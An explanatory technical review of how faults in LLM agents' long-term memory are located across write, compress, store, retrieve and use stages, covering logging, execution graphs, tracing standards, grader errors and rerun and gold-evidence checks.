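# Locating Faults in Agent Memory: Write, Compress, Store, Retrieve and Use

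## The stages of an agent's memory and what it means for one to fail

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks over many steps, reading messages, calling tools and acting on the results. Many agents also have a long-term memory, which is stored text that carries information from one conversation into later ones. When such an agent gives a wrong answer, the language model may have reasoned badly, or the fact it needed may have been lost somewhere in the memory. These two failures look much the same from the outside. Locating the fault means working out which one happened and at what point.

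An agent's memory sits outside its base model (the language model alone) because training fixes the model's weights and they do not change in use. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the point that developers cannot update those weights rapidly. Any information about a particular user must therefore reach the model through its context window, the text it receives with each call. That text has a limited length and does not outlast the session. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant without a memory that works out the directory layout again every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Developers therefore put the memory in the harness, the software around the base model that runs tools, manages stored data and assembles prompts.

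### One fact, five stages

Suppose a user chatting about restaurants in March says, "I am deathly allergic to peanuts". That sentence is an example from *MemFail*, a benchmark for memory failures (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the story is made up to show the stages.

- **Write.** The harness turns the conversation into a record, one stored unit of memory: "User has a life-threatening peanut allergy."
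- **Compress.** In April the harness merges that record with other notes about food. Summarising and updating belong here too, since they also rewrite information the memory already holds.
- **Store.** The merged record stays in a database through the summer, past expiry rules, clean-ups and perhaps a move to new software.
- **Retrieve.** In September the user asks for a dinner menu. The harness searches the store, usually by comparing numerical representations of the request and of each record, and puts the closest few into the prompt.
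- **Use.** The model writes the menu with those records in view.

Some systems skip stages. A system that keeps the whole history in the prompt doesn't need to retrieve anything, and one that stores raw chunks of conversation can't lose details during extraction because it has no extraction step.

Each stage can fail, and the literature documents failures at most of them. At the write stage, Garg and colleagues gave several memory systems a story about a man named Thorne, who builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored records mentioned the automatons and a vague link to spikes in focus, but omitted the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would build one at 5 out of 10, the model hedged.

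*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more obvious failure at the compress stage. A very small model (0.6 billion parameters) compared a new hiking preference with a stored fact about the user's car and chose "update", which replaced the fact about the car with the preference. An 8-billion-parameter model kept the fact about the car.

In one example of a retrieval failure, Garg and colleagues stored three linked facts: Carlos adores rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The search returned only the first fact and a note about someone else's scarves. When asked what Carlos ends up doing, the model picked "back up files". At the use stage, *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found counting and aggregation failures in one system, EverMemOS, where the model had the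 evidence in its prompt but still got the total wrong.

Published studies offer little evidence of store faults, such as an expiry rule that deletes every record no query has touched for ninety days, including the allergy. Deng and colleagues saw no deletion errors in the 160 failures they annotated, but only one of their four systems deletes anything, and deletions made up about 1% of its memory operations. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) treats the store as a separate place where faults can occur, during maintenance events such as flushing or migration. Its main experiment, though, replaced the model that maintains the memory. Systems that keep separate records and search them lost at most 3 percentage points more of their stored facts than a control run, while systems that rewrite their memory lost up to 64 points more. Because that damage came through rewriting,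 it is mostly a compress fault under the definitions used here, and the store stage itself remains almost unmeasured.

### What counts as a fault

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, give the most usable formal definition. Let *x* be the conversation turn that states a fact, *m*₀ the record first written from it, *m*₁ to *m*ₙ the later versions of that record, *C* the context retrieved for a question, and *â* the answer. The fact has to travel along a chain:

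*x* → *m*₀ → *m*₁ → … → *m*ₙ → *C* → *â*

The first arrow is write, the arrows between versions are compress, the arrow into *C* is retrieve and the last arrow is use. There is no arrow for store because their system only adds and merges records. A five-stage version needs a store arrow between *mₙ* and *C* to show whether the final version still exists when the question is asked.

Any stage other than use is faulty for a question when its input contains a needed fact and its output does not. The write stage is faulty if *x* contains the fact but *m*₀ does not. Compress is faulty if one version contains the fact but the next does not, and retrieve is faulty if *m*ₙ contains it but the record never reaches *C*. The use stage outputs an answer, which may not restate the fact, so it is faulty if *C* contains every needed fact but *â* differs from the gold answer, the answer known to be correct.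 The source stage is the earliest faulty stage across all the facts the question needs.

Some failures are harder to assign to a stage. A merge can keep a fact but bury it in a record so long that search no longer finds it. Jiang and colleagues attribute this failure to the merge, since splitting the record again restores the answer. Retrieval can also return the right record along with others that mislead the model, which they count as a retrieval failure. If the user asks about something that never came up in any conversation and the model invents a reply, the fault lies in use, because no evidence was missing from memory. A correct answer has no source stage, even if the memory worked badly. Garg and colleagues describe a question about the colour of blood for which the search returned a note on fortune cookies, but the model answered correctly from what it had learned in training.

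Where the fault lies also depends on what one takes the needed fact to be, as two examples from Garg and colleagues show. A cat named Pixel watches birds *only* on the kitchen windowsill, but the memory kept that she is often drawn there. They call this a storage failure because the "only" is gone. A terrier named Nacho does his barking routine *only* when perched on the upstairs balcony, but the record reads "usually". Asked whether he would start it while he was sitting downstairs, the model answered that he probably would, since he was likely to trot up to the balcony first. They call this a reasoning failure because nothing in the records supports the trip upstairs. By the definition above, both are faults of writing, because the record about Nacho also leaves out the fact that the question needed.

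Deng and colleagues examine single operations rather than stages, and look for the "earliest decisive faulty operation". This is a faulty operation with everything upstream correct, where replacing its output with the right one would make the final answer correct if every later step worked perfectly. The two definitions usually agree. They differ when a question needs two facts and two unrelated write operations each dropped one. Jiang and colleagues' rule still places the fault at the write stage, but under Deng and colleagues' rule no single operation is decisive, because correcting either leaves the other fact missing. Deng and colleagues therefore extend their definition to a smallest set of operations that must be corrected together.

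### One wrong answer, five repairs

In the September example, the agent proposes satay with peanut sauce. A fault at any of the five stages could have produced this menu, and we can't tell from its wording which stage failed.

| Source stage | What the memory turns out to hold | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Write | No record ever mentioned the allergy, or the first one reads "careful with nuts" | Rewrite the record from the original conversation |
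| Compress | An earlier version has the allergy; the current one lacks it | Redo the merge from the earlier versions |
| Store | The record was intact until an expiry rule deleted it | Restore it and change the rule |
| Retrieve | The record is intact but ranked too low to reach the prompt | Search again with a better query |
| Use | The record was in the prompt | Answer again from the evidence |

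The repairs come from Jiang and colleagues, except in the store row. Applying the wrong repair mostly wastes effort. Garg and colleagues varied how many records each search returned. Returning more raised accuracy on tasks where retrieval was the weak point, but barely changed it where the summaries had already lost the detail, because the extra records were damaged too.

### The same stages under other names

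Hardly any two papers divide the process into the same stages. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses extraction, retrieval and generation, and defines a failure at each stage by what it takes to recover the answer. If the records already in the prompt are enough, the fault is in generation. If recovering the answer requires adding all the records made from the evidence, the fault is in retrieval. If even those records are not enough, the fault is in extraction, which on this test would include losses from later rewriting. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) has only two memory-related categories, and its "retrieval failure" explicitly includes cases where the record does not exist in the store.

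| Work | Write | Compress | Store | Retrieve | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | write | update | none | retrieve | answer |
| Deng and colleagues | extraction | update | deletion | retrieval | response |
| Du | write | manage | manage | read | the agent's policy |
| Mao and colleagues | write | manage | manage | a search step, outside the three stages | read |
| Hu and colleagues | formation | evolution | evolution | retrieval | the agent's policy |
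| Garg and colleagues | summarization | storage | storage | retrieval | reasoning |
| Zhu and colleagues | write | write | store | read | utilization |
| Fang and colleagues | extraction | extraction | extraction | retrieval | generation |
| *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks* | retrieval failure | retrieval failure | retrieval failure | retrieval failure | utilization failure |

The table fits the papers only roughly, and some terms change meaning between them. "Read" means fetching records in Du and in Zhu and colleagues, but answering from them in Mao and colleagues, so a "read error" can be a different fault in different papers. "Storage" in Garg and colleagues covers failures to overwrite an outdated fact and failures to record a fact at all, and has little to do with keeping records safe. The system Mem0, for example, scored badly on storage because it issued too few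 write commands to capture a long text.

Zhu and colleagues treat writing and compressing as a single stage. This is practical because many systems use one command to summarise a conversation and save the result, and an observer who sees only the final store cannot always tell which step lost a fact. Garg and colleagues face this problem when a system garbles a fact and then writes nothing, which they classify by convention as a storage error.

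The use stage can be divided further into comprehension and application. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a user has told an agent about a pollen allergy, and the agent recommends a spring picnic in an open field. If the search retrieved that conversation, the model may have missed the constraint (a failure of comprehension), or it may have recognized the constraint but not acted on it (a failure of application). Comprehension failures were the most common across the paper's conditions, though retrieval caused nearly half the errors for explicitly stated preferences.

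### The base model's part in each stage

An agent's memory and its model are often not separate parts, so a failure can't always be blamed on just one of them. In the systems Mao and colleagues studied, writing, managing and answering are three separate calls to a language model, each with its own prompt, and only the search runs without one. Jiang and colleagues' system also uses a single model for everything except scoring records. If a record lost the word "deathly", the fault is located in the memory, but it is also a mistake the base model made months earlier, when it was called to write or manage the memory rather than to answer.

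A better model can help only at the stages it performs, and even there it may not. Zhu and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger model, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-6-luna, inside the same memory designs over 50 sessions. Where the model only reads what a search index returns, accuracy on facts still in the store fell by 37 points with either model. Where the agent keeps its own notes, the stronger model cut the share of facts missing from memory at the end from 76% to 9%. But in a design that repeatedly consolidates its notes to fit a fixed budget, the stronger model lost 97% of the facts, against 88% for the weaker one. Garg and colleagues upgraded only the model inside the memory system and found no gain on most tasks and sometimes a loss, because stronger models can write wordier records that clutter the prompt. A separate test is needed to tell whether the final model call would have succeeded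 with the evidence in hand.

### Where an error begins and where it shows

Research on agent failures had mostly looked for a faulty step, such as a bad tool call or inference, in the fairly short log of a single task. Deng and colleagues argue that memory failures do not fit this approach. The harness may store a preference correctly, overwrite it some sessions later, and produce a wrong answer only when a question depends on it. The log of the failing session then does not contain the faulty write. The full history does, but it can run to tens of megabytes, and a list of events in time order does not show which operation changed which record. Deng and colleagues therefore build execution graphs.

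Jiang and colleagues measured how often memory failures begin at an earlier stage than the one where they appear. Their system, running on a 4-billion-parameter model, failed 467 questions about conversations with images, and they traced 394 of those failures to a source stage. All 394 showed up in the answer, but 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing, 10% in updating and only the remaining 38% in the answer itself. These shares come from one small model and one benchmark, and would change with a different memory design.

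Checking an agent's answer against the record it cites can miss an error in the record itself. In one example, a record labels a photograph of a wallflower as frangipani. Asked which photos show frangipani, the agent retrieves the record, cites it and returns the wallflower. The answer agrees with the record, so the check finds nothing wrong. In the same study, when false values were planted in records, 97% of the resulting wrong answers quoted a corrupted record in support. Asking the agent to try again only sends it back to the same label, and the record stays in memory, where it can affect later questions about flowers. The mistake can be found only by comparing the record with the photograph from which the model wrote it.

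## Recording what the memory did

Developers need information to tell the five explanations of the satay menu apart, and a harness doesn't otherwise need to keep it. An update overwrites a record's old text, a search discards its scores after picking the closest few records, and the prompt is gone after the model answers. By September nobody can recover what the memory contained in April, so developers have to decide what to log before anything fails.

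### What to log

| What to log | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Input and output of every model call, including the calls that write and compress | Did the model see the fact and leave it out, or did it never see it? |
| Every version of every record, with its dates and other metadata | Which rewrite lost the fact? |
| Provenance, meaning the conversation turns behind each record | Does the record match what the user said? |
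| The search query, and the rank and score of each candidate record, including those below the cutoff | Did the search narrowly miss the record, or never come close? |
| The assembled prompt, exactly as the harness sent it | Did the record reach the model? |
| Deletions, expiry, migrations and other maintenance | Did the record still exist when the user asked? |
| Model version and prompt version for each call | Did a change of model or instructions come just before the loss? |
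| In tests, the grader's input, rubric and decision | Was the answer wrong at all? |

The last row comes from *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They point out that an unstable judge or a brittle matching rule can cause a good answer to be recorded as a failure. They also explain that the prompt's parts come from the test, the harness and the model provider and can be hard to reassemble afterwards, which is why the prompt needs its own row.

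Two other rows are easy to fill in with too little detail. Deng and colleagues found that some Mem0 updates changed a record's date but not its text. A log of the text alone would miss this change. They also found failures in EverMemOS that began in its reranker, a second model that reorders the search results. EverMemOS takes the top 50 records from each of two searches and then cuts the list to ten. A log of the final ten shows that the needed record is missing, but not whether either search had found it.

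### From a log to a graph

A log in time order doesn't link operations to the records they changed, so an investigator has to work out those links by matching identifiers and text. The log can also be too long to give a model in full. When Deng and colleagues gave a model the log as one flat text, they could keep only the latest 600,000 tokens (word fragments), which cut many of the early operations, where the writing happens.

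Their execution graph stores the links directly. It has two kinds of node. A *variable* is a piece of data, such as a message, a version of a record or a prompt. An *operation* is a step that reads some variables and produces others, such as a model call or a search. Arrows run from each input variable to the operation and from the operation to each output. Here is a small graph for the allergy, with invented messages, in which a new preference overwrites the old record:

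| Operation | Reads | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| *o*₁, extract (March) | *v*₁: "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" | *v*₂: record 17, version 1, "User has a life-threatening peanut allergy" |
| *o*₂, update (April) | *v*₂, and *v*₃: "I'm really into Thai food lately" | *v*₄: record 17, version 2, "User enjoys Thai food" |
| *o*₃, search (September) | *v*₄, and *v*₅: "Plan a dinner menu for Friday" | *v*₆: the retrieved context, which contains *v*₄ |
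| *o*₄, answer (September) | *v*₅ and *v*₆ | *v*₇: satay with peanut sauce |

An investigator can start from the menu and follow the arrows backwards:

*v*₇ ← *o*₄ ← *v*₆ ← *o*₃ ← *v*₄ ← *o*₂ ← *v*₂ ← *o*₁ ← *v*₁

The allergy is in *v*₁ and *v*₂ but not in *v*₄, so *o*₂ lost it. The search and the answer steps worked correctly on the input they received. Any operation that never touched these variables is irrelevant to the investigation, however many ran between April and September.

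This works only because each version of record 17 has its own node. If the record had a single node, *o*₂ would both read from it and write to it, creating a loop, and the node would hold only the latest text. Deletion produces nothing to link to, so Deng and colleagues add a fixed marker that stands for "deleted" and link the removed record to it. If an expiry rule had removed the allergy, the path forward from *v*₂ would end at that marker. In MemTrace, their attribution method, a language model explores a graph of this kind.

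### Adding the tracing to the code

GraphTracer, an earlier method, infers the links after the run by applying language models and pattern matching to the log. Deng and colleagues object that this gets expensive for long histories, and that links inferred from text may not match what the program did. They instead add tracing statements to the memory system's source code, using smartcomment, a Python package they wrote for the purpose. The developer marks where an operation begins, what it reads and produces, and which output depends on which input. Tracing deletion in Mem0 took two such statements.

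Tracking a record's identity is awkward because a program may pass the record along, copy it, or save it as text and rebuild it later, and the graph has to treat all of these as the same record. The developer therefore supplies a rule for deciding when two objects count as one. Links between variables aren't central to what general tracing tools such as MLflow and Langfuse store. PyTorch and similar frameworks can capture these links automatically, but only for programs built from the frameworks' own data types, and memory systems rarely are.

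When developers mark code by hand, any operation they leave unmarked creates a gap in the graph. They also choose how finely to divide the work. EverMemOS searches, uses a model to judge whether the results are sufficient, and may then rewrite the query and search again. If the needed record is missing and the model judges the results sufficient, either the search or the judgement could be at fault. Deng and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by merging these steps into one operation, so their graph locates the fault in retrieval as a whole.

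The graphs average 2,263 nodes and 3,614 edges, too many to display at once, so the people who labelled the failures worked from partial views around the relevant messages.

### A test with planted faults

A structured trace takes more work to produce than a transcript. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a trace makes faults easier to find, using their own harness, Recuris. Recuris keeps a library of skills, which are written instructions distilled from earlier tasks, and a working memory that lists each goal of the current task as pending, done or blocked. An invocation policy decides when to give the model a skill, and checkers decide whether a tool's result justifies marking a goal as done. At each step, the harness logs the working memory, the skills it supplied, the action and its result,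 the proposed change to the working memory, the checkers' decision and the final saved state.

The researchers planted a known fault in one component of a working setup and asked a judge which component was to blame. The same judge saw either the outcome alone, the raw transcript or the structured trace. It judged nine cases for each of three components twice, giving 54 verdicts for each kind of evidence. The test was a simulated retail help desk. The researchers left out the checkers because removing them did not change the success rate, so failures in those cases were noise.

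| Evidence | Skill faults named correctly | Working-memory faults | Invocation faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.0% | 38.9% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Raw transcript | 61.1% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| Structured trace | 72.2% | 83.3% | 38.9% | 64.8% |

A judge that always named the same component would average 33.3%. The judge barely beat that with the raw transcript and did much worse with the outcome alone. When it blamed a component, it was right 27.6% of the time with the transcript and 64.4% with the trace, averaged over the three components (macro precision). With the trace, the judge stopped blaming the skills for faults elsewhere.

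How much the structured trace helps depends on what the transcript already contains. A faulty skill leads to a wrong argument in a tool call, which is visible in the transcript, so the trace adds little. A corrupted working memory is visible in the logged states but not in the dialogue. In an invocation fault, the harness fails to supply a skill it should have, and the transcript has no entry for the omission. The judge named invocation faults in 7 of 18 verdicts with the structured trace and in none without it.

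Yu and colleagues also found an unplanted fault of this kind. An automated process revised the memory over several rounds. The trace showed that with one fourth-round version, the harness supplied no skills on any of the 86 test tasks, whereas with the second-round version it had supplied about 18 per attempt. The fourth-round version scored little better than a memory with no skills, which had looked like diminishing returns.

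Eighteen verdicts per cell is a small sample, and the trace came from a harness built to log the same components the judge had to choose between. Those components also differ from the five stages, though a skill that never arrives is close to a retrieval fault. Still, the result suggests a small addition to the logging list: empty results. An extraction call that returned nothing to save from the March conversation should leave an entry, and so should a decision to answer without searching.

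### What tracing standards cover

Developers can use an existing format for all this. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring software, in which a trace consists of *spans*, each describing one operation with its timing and a set of named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the attributes for a model call. They include the model the harness requested and the model that answered (for instance "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613"), which covers the model half of the version row above. The prompt, output and system instructions are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information.

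OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Its notice *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved in June 2026 and now cover retrieval and memory operations, but that as of August 21 they were still marked "Development" and had no official release.

*Memory*, Latitude's documentation for a monitoring tool that reads these memory spans, lists seven operations. Five act on records (create, update, create-or-update, delete and search), and two create or delete a whole store. Six attributes describe them: the operation, the store, the record, the number of records, the search query and the records' content. The tool uses these to build its own version history. It saves the full text at every write, shows the difference from the previous version and links each change to the session that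 caused it. This would be enough to show that record 17 lost the allergy in April.

Much of the logging list is still missing from those attributes. None identifies the conversation turns behind a record, so a record can be traced only to its session. None links to an earlier version, so the tool has to infer the order from the record's identifier and the time of each write. This fails when a merge turns two records into a third with a new identifier. Search spans can describe the records the search returned, but not those below the cutoff. Expiry and migration have no operation of their own and appear only if someone writes code to report them as deletions or updates. A developer can add custom attributes for all of these, but other tools won't be able to interpret them.

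Surveys of the available software found similar gaps. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 monitoring tools in August 2025. All handled logs and traces, but only Langfuse had metrics for retrieval. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the provenance of an agent's state as a gap in the open-source software it reviewed.

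With content capture off, Latitude shows that a record changed but replaces its text with the note "Content not captured". An investigator can still see that record 17 existed in September and that the search returned it. The same kind of information would reveal a deleted record or one that the search failed to return. Identifying write, compress and use faults requires reading what the record said, so an investigator can't find them with content capture off.

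### Cost and privacy

Wang and colleagues list the volume of data as one of the main problems in monitoring agents, especially when the log includes checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agent's whole state. Checkpoints let a developer return to an earlier state, but two checkpoints taken a week apart don't show which operation changed a record in between. A version history does, and it can be much smaller, because the harness stores each version once and search logs can record just its identifier and score. The assembled prompt is worth saving in full, because reconstructing it later can introduce mistakes.

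Tracing should not affect the agent's accuracy, because a tracing statement only copies values that the program already holds. Provenance can be an exception if it has to be precise. The harness can link each extracted record to all the turns it passed to the extraction call without changing the extraction prompt. If the call covered twenty turns, linking a fact to one of them takes more work, and the easy way is to ask the extracting model which turn it came from. That changes the model's prompt, so a developer who does this should compare accuracy with and without the request.

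Privacy is harder to settle. Deng and colleagues used synthetic conversations, but for real users they call for informed consent, access controls, secure storage and, where possible, anonymisation. Anonymising can remove the fact an investigator needs, such as a medical allergy. Deletion causes a similar conflict, even without a legal duty to keep logs. If the user asks the agent to forget the allergy, deleting record 17 leaves the fact in the version history, in the logged March conversation and in every saved prompt that included it. Removing it from those places too respects the request, but a later investigator will see little more than that a deletion took place.

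## Sorting failures before blaming a stage

With a good log in hand, it is tempting to go straight from a wrong answer to the stage that caused it. Many wrong answers have no such stage. The grader may have made a mistake, or the model may have answered badly by chance, or it may be unable to answer even with the right evidence in its prompt. An investigator can screen these cases out with four checks, in this order:

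1. Check the question and the grading, and whether the needed fact ever came up in a conversation.
2. Run the unchanged system again on the same question.
3. Have the model answer from the gold evidence, meaning the passages of the history that support the gold answer.
4. If that works, ask which stage lost the evidence.

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| The gold answer or the grade is wrong | There was no failure, and the test needs correcting |
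| Nobody ever stated the fact | The memory had nothing to keep |
| The rerun gives a correct answer | The outcome is unstable, so one failure says little about any defect |
| The answer stays wrong with gold evidence | The cause is probably the answering model, its prompt or the grading, and repairing the memory alone won't help |
| The answer is correct only with gold evidence | The model can answer, so something went wrong between the conversation and the answer |

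The order of the checks matters because a wrong gold answer can go unnoticed through every later check and look like a persistent failure. If the investigator supplies gold evidence without first rerunning the system, a failure that a rerun alone would have fixed looks like a memory fault.

### Checking the question and the grade

Many memory studies use LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long two-person conversations with 1,540 answerable questions. *We audited LoCoMo* (Penfield Labs, 2026) reported that 99 of the gold answers to these questions, or 6.4%, were wrong. One gold answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the speaker says only "this beauty" and the image caption reads "a red sports car". Another gives a Sunday as the date for "last Saturday". The audit appeared on a company blog, but a manual review in *Mnemosyne* (2025) also found inaccurate gold answers, and valid answers that the grader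 had marked wrong.

Grader mistakes and wrong gold answers can make up a large part of what looks like failure. In *LazyMem*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores raw messages and condenses them only when a question arrives. They removed these grading errors before assigning the rest to stages. The system scored 0.68 on 314 LoCoMo questions, which implies about 100 errors, but only 60 remained after this step. On 100 questions from LongMemEval, another memory benchmark, all 15 errors remained.

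The grader is usually a language model, and its reliability depends on how fine a distinction it has to make. In *A-TMA* (2026), a human regraded 100 answers without seeing the model's grades. The human and the model agreed on 93% when answers were graded only as acceptable or not, but on 80% when partial credit was an option. Many of the disagreements concerned relative dates, or answers that named the right thing but left out a required qualifier. Summaries tend to lose the same kind of detail, such as the "only" missing from the record about Pixel the cat.

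Graders also pass answers they should fail. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every LoCoMo question and had the usual model grade them. It accepted 63%. It caught about 89% of wrong names and dates, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague answers with the right topic but none of the details. Weak retrieval tends to produce such vague answers, so an investigator who looks only at recorded failures will miss some real memory faults. A sample of the passes is worth regrading too.

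### Facts that nobody mentioned

A test may expect the agent to know something the user never had a reason to say. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, checked for this directly. They created 50 simulated users with 31 hidden traits, skills and experiences each, such as a preference for blunt feedback. For each of these 1,550 facts they wrote an everyday task that gave the user an opening to reveal it without asking for it. Afterwards one model tried to reconstruct each fact from the agent's memory, and another scored the result from 0 to 1. Scores below 0.75 went through up to three questions:

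- Could this task have led the user to reveal the fact? A judge decides from the task and the fact alone. If the answer is no, the test is at fault.
- Did the conversation reveal enough to infer the fact? If so, the failure belongs to the memory.
- If it didn't, did the assistant ever bring up the topic? If not, the assistant failed to draw the fact out. If it did, the simulated user held back.

An agent with no memory gives the clearest count because it misses all 1,550 facts, so every one goes through the questions. The judge found enough evidence in the conversation for 1,410 of them. Of the other 140, it attributed 73 to the task, 62 to the assistant and 5 to the simulated user. With Mem0's whole store available, 589 facts were still missing, and 95 of those (16%) had no evidence in the conversation.

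The judge reads only the conversation designed to bring out a fact, so it can miss a mention of that fact elsewhere. When the reconstruction could use only the five records that Mem0's search returned, the number of facts blamed on the assistant or the user rose from 51 to 180, although the conversations were the same. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to evidence that was weak or came from a different task. An investigator should search the whole history before concluding that the user never said something.

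Human reviewers agreed with the judge on whether the user had revealed the fact in 71 of 86 cases. The cause assigned to a failure depended more on the choice of judge. The original judge, GPT-5.4-mini, attributed 9% of failures to the assistant not raising the topic, while GPT-5.5 attributed 25%. Some low scores were grading mistakes. For example, one user wanted firm correction, a trait named "pushback tolerance". A reconstruction that began "high pushback tolerance" scored 0 and one that began "low pushback tolerance" scored 0.75, though both then said that the user wanted tighter corrections.

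### Running the unchanged system again

Fang and colleagues made the fullest study of the remaining checks. They examined self-evolving memory systems, in which an agent tests the memory on a set of questions, diagnoses the failures, edits the memory software and keeps the edit if the score rises. The agent treats every wrong answer as something to repair, so the researchers asked how many wrong answers could be fixed by changing the memory.

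In MemPro, one of the systems, an agent rewrites the memory program's own code. Its starting version got 117 of 462 answers wrong on three samples of LoCoMo questions. On a second run with no changes, it got 39 of those 117 right but 22 of the other 345 wrong, which raised its score by 3.7 percentage points.

To find the source of this instability, Fang and colleagues repeated one part of the process at a time on a sample of 154 questions:

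| What they repeated | Outcomes that flipped between runs |
|---|---|
| Grading the same answers | 0.4% |
| Answering from the same stored memory | 7.5% |
| Rebuilding the memory, then answering | 7.8% |

In MemPro, then, nearly all the instability comes from generating the answer. EvolveMem, a system that tunes the settings of a fixed memory pipeline, behaves differently. Answering twice from the same memory flipped 3.5% of its outcomes, but rebuilding the memory with unchanged code flipped 17%. (EvolveMem's figures count an answer as correct if it shares any words with the gold answer, so they don't compare exactly with MemPro's.)

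A rerun should start from the stored memory as it was when the failure occurred. Rebuilding the memory may produce different records, so a correct answer would be weak evidence about the records that failed. Rebuilding can still be a useful second test. If the system keeps failing on the old records but succeeds on rebuilt ones, the write stage may be at fault.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it always choose the most likely next word, didn't remove the randomness. Two such runs of MemPro still differed on 12 of 78 questions, and five calls with an identical prompt returned five different texts.

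One correct rerun doesn't rule out a memory fault either. About half of the MemPro questions that failed once and then passed on a second run failed again on a third. In the dinner menu example, if the second run proposes grilled fish, the agent may have remembered the allergy or may just have picked a dish without peanuts. Checking the saved prompt can show whether it included the allergy record.

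Fang and colleagues later used a stricter procedure, with two full runs followed by a replay of the failures at temperature zero. In one sample of 154 questions, the first run produced 42 failures. Of these, 16 were answered correctly in the second run and another 6 in the replay, which left 20 that failed every time.

### Answering from gold evidence

Fang and colleagues replayed each of the 117 LoCoMo failures once at temperature zero and gave the model gold evidence only if the replay also failed. They did the same for failures on Mem-Gallery, a benchmark of conversations with images.

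| Outcome | LoCoMo | Mem-Gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on replay | 36 (31%) | 28 (21%) |
| Still wrong with gold evidence | 40 (34%) | 52 (38%) |
| No gold evidence exists | 1 (1%) | 21 (15%) |
| Correct only with gold evidence | 40 (34%) | 35 (26%) |
| All failures | 117 | 136 |

The question of which stage was at fault applies only to the failures in the fourth row. On LongMemEval, 10 of the 25 failures (40%) were in that row. Someone who skipped the replay on LoCoMo could have blamed a stage for as many as 76 failures instead of 40, because the system would probably also have answered the 36 unstable cases correctly with gold evidence.

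These shares depend heavily on which questions are in the sample. In one of the three LoCoMo samples, 18 of the 35 failed questions were answered correctly only with gold evidence. In another, with the same system, 7 of 42 were.

Gold evidence didn't fix 40 of the LoCoMo failures. Fang and colleagues gave the same evidence to four models with a neutral prompt, and in 27 of the 40 cases at least one model answered correctly. For those, a different model or prompt would have been enough. All four models failed on the other 13, some of which may have wrong gold answers. The procedure began with the replay, so any wrong gold answers stayed in the sample of 462, which would contain about 30 at Penfield Labs' error rate.

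Gold evidence can also be incomplete. When Yu and colleagues gave LazyMem's answering model only the gold passages, it scored 0.82 on LongMemEval and 0.75 on LoCoMo. The larger version of LazyMem scored 0.93 on LongMemEval using messages it had retrieved itself, so the gold passages must sometimes lack context that the model needs. If an answer is still wrong with gold evidence, the investigator should try again with the surrounding conversation before ruling out the memory as the cause. Supplying correct evidence for every question is also a way to measure how much accuracy a stage loses.

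### Asking which stage lost the evidence

Fang and colleagues then applied their tests for extraction, retrieval and generation faults to the remaining failures. The tests require knowing which source turns each memory came from, so in EvolveMem they asked the extracting model to cite those turns and checked whether the request affected accuracy. The average score on 180 questions changed by 0.5 points, less than the 0.9-point difference between two extractions with unchanged code. The check could only rule out effects larger than about 4 points. Asking for citations made extraction cost about 22% more.

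The stage labels were fairly reliable. A human who read 92 failures without seeing the test results chose the same stage as the tests in 86% of the cases where both assigned one. When a second model ran the tests on LoCoMo, its labels for individual failures often differed from the first model's, but the most common stage was the same in 14 of 16 rounds. The labels are therefore more reliable for identifying the most common source of failures than for explaining a single wrong answer.

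### Editing the stage with the most failures

Knowing where most failures begin helps with repairs. In EvolveMem and AutoResearchClaw, another self-evolving system, 17 of the 28 edits to the stage with the most failures raised the score by more than the noise, compared with only 1 of the 42 edits to other stages. The systems rarely targeted the right stage unaided. EvolveMem missed it in 56 of its 67 proposed changes, and in many cases it diagnosed a retrieval failure but proposed a change to answering.

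All 17 successful edits came before the system had switched on semantic search, which matches records by meaning as well as by shared words, so much of the advantage may come from that one upgrade. In a further experiment, Fang and colleagues had EvolveMem choose from a fixed menu of edits according to which stage had the most failures. It gained 12.3 points over seven rounds, compared with 7.9 when a language model chose freely and 8.3 when the choice was random. But 10.5 of the 12.3 points came in the first round, which also suggests that one upgrade may account for much of the advantage.

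Edits to the right stage broke about 4–6% of correct answers, as did other edits, because every question uses the same components. A new search setting meant to fix one kind of failure also changes which records reach the prompt for questions the system already answered correctly. Of the 499 correct answers that edits broke, 427 were to questions whose retrieved records had changed.

One edit changed how EvolveMem planned its searches. It targeted the right stage and repaired 6 answers, but broke 21. Before the edit, the system correctly answered "Canada" when asked which country Evan was visiting in May 2023. Afterward, a record about his road trip to Jasper no longer reached the prompt, and the system replied that it didn't have enough information. Changing the answer prompt can also break correct answers, even when retrieval stays the same. After one such edit, AutoResearchClaw stopped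 naming Under Armour as a likely sponsor and declined to answer, although the supporting record was still in the prompt.

Fang and colleagues describe the trade-off with an approximate formula:

change in accuracy ≈ (1 − *p*)*φr* − *ph* + noise

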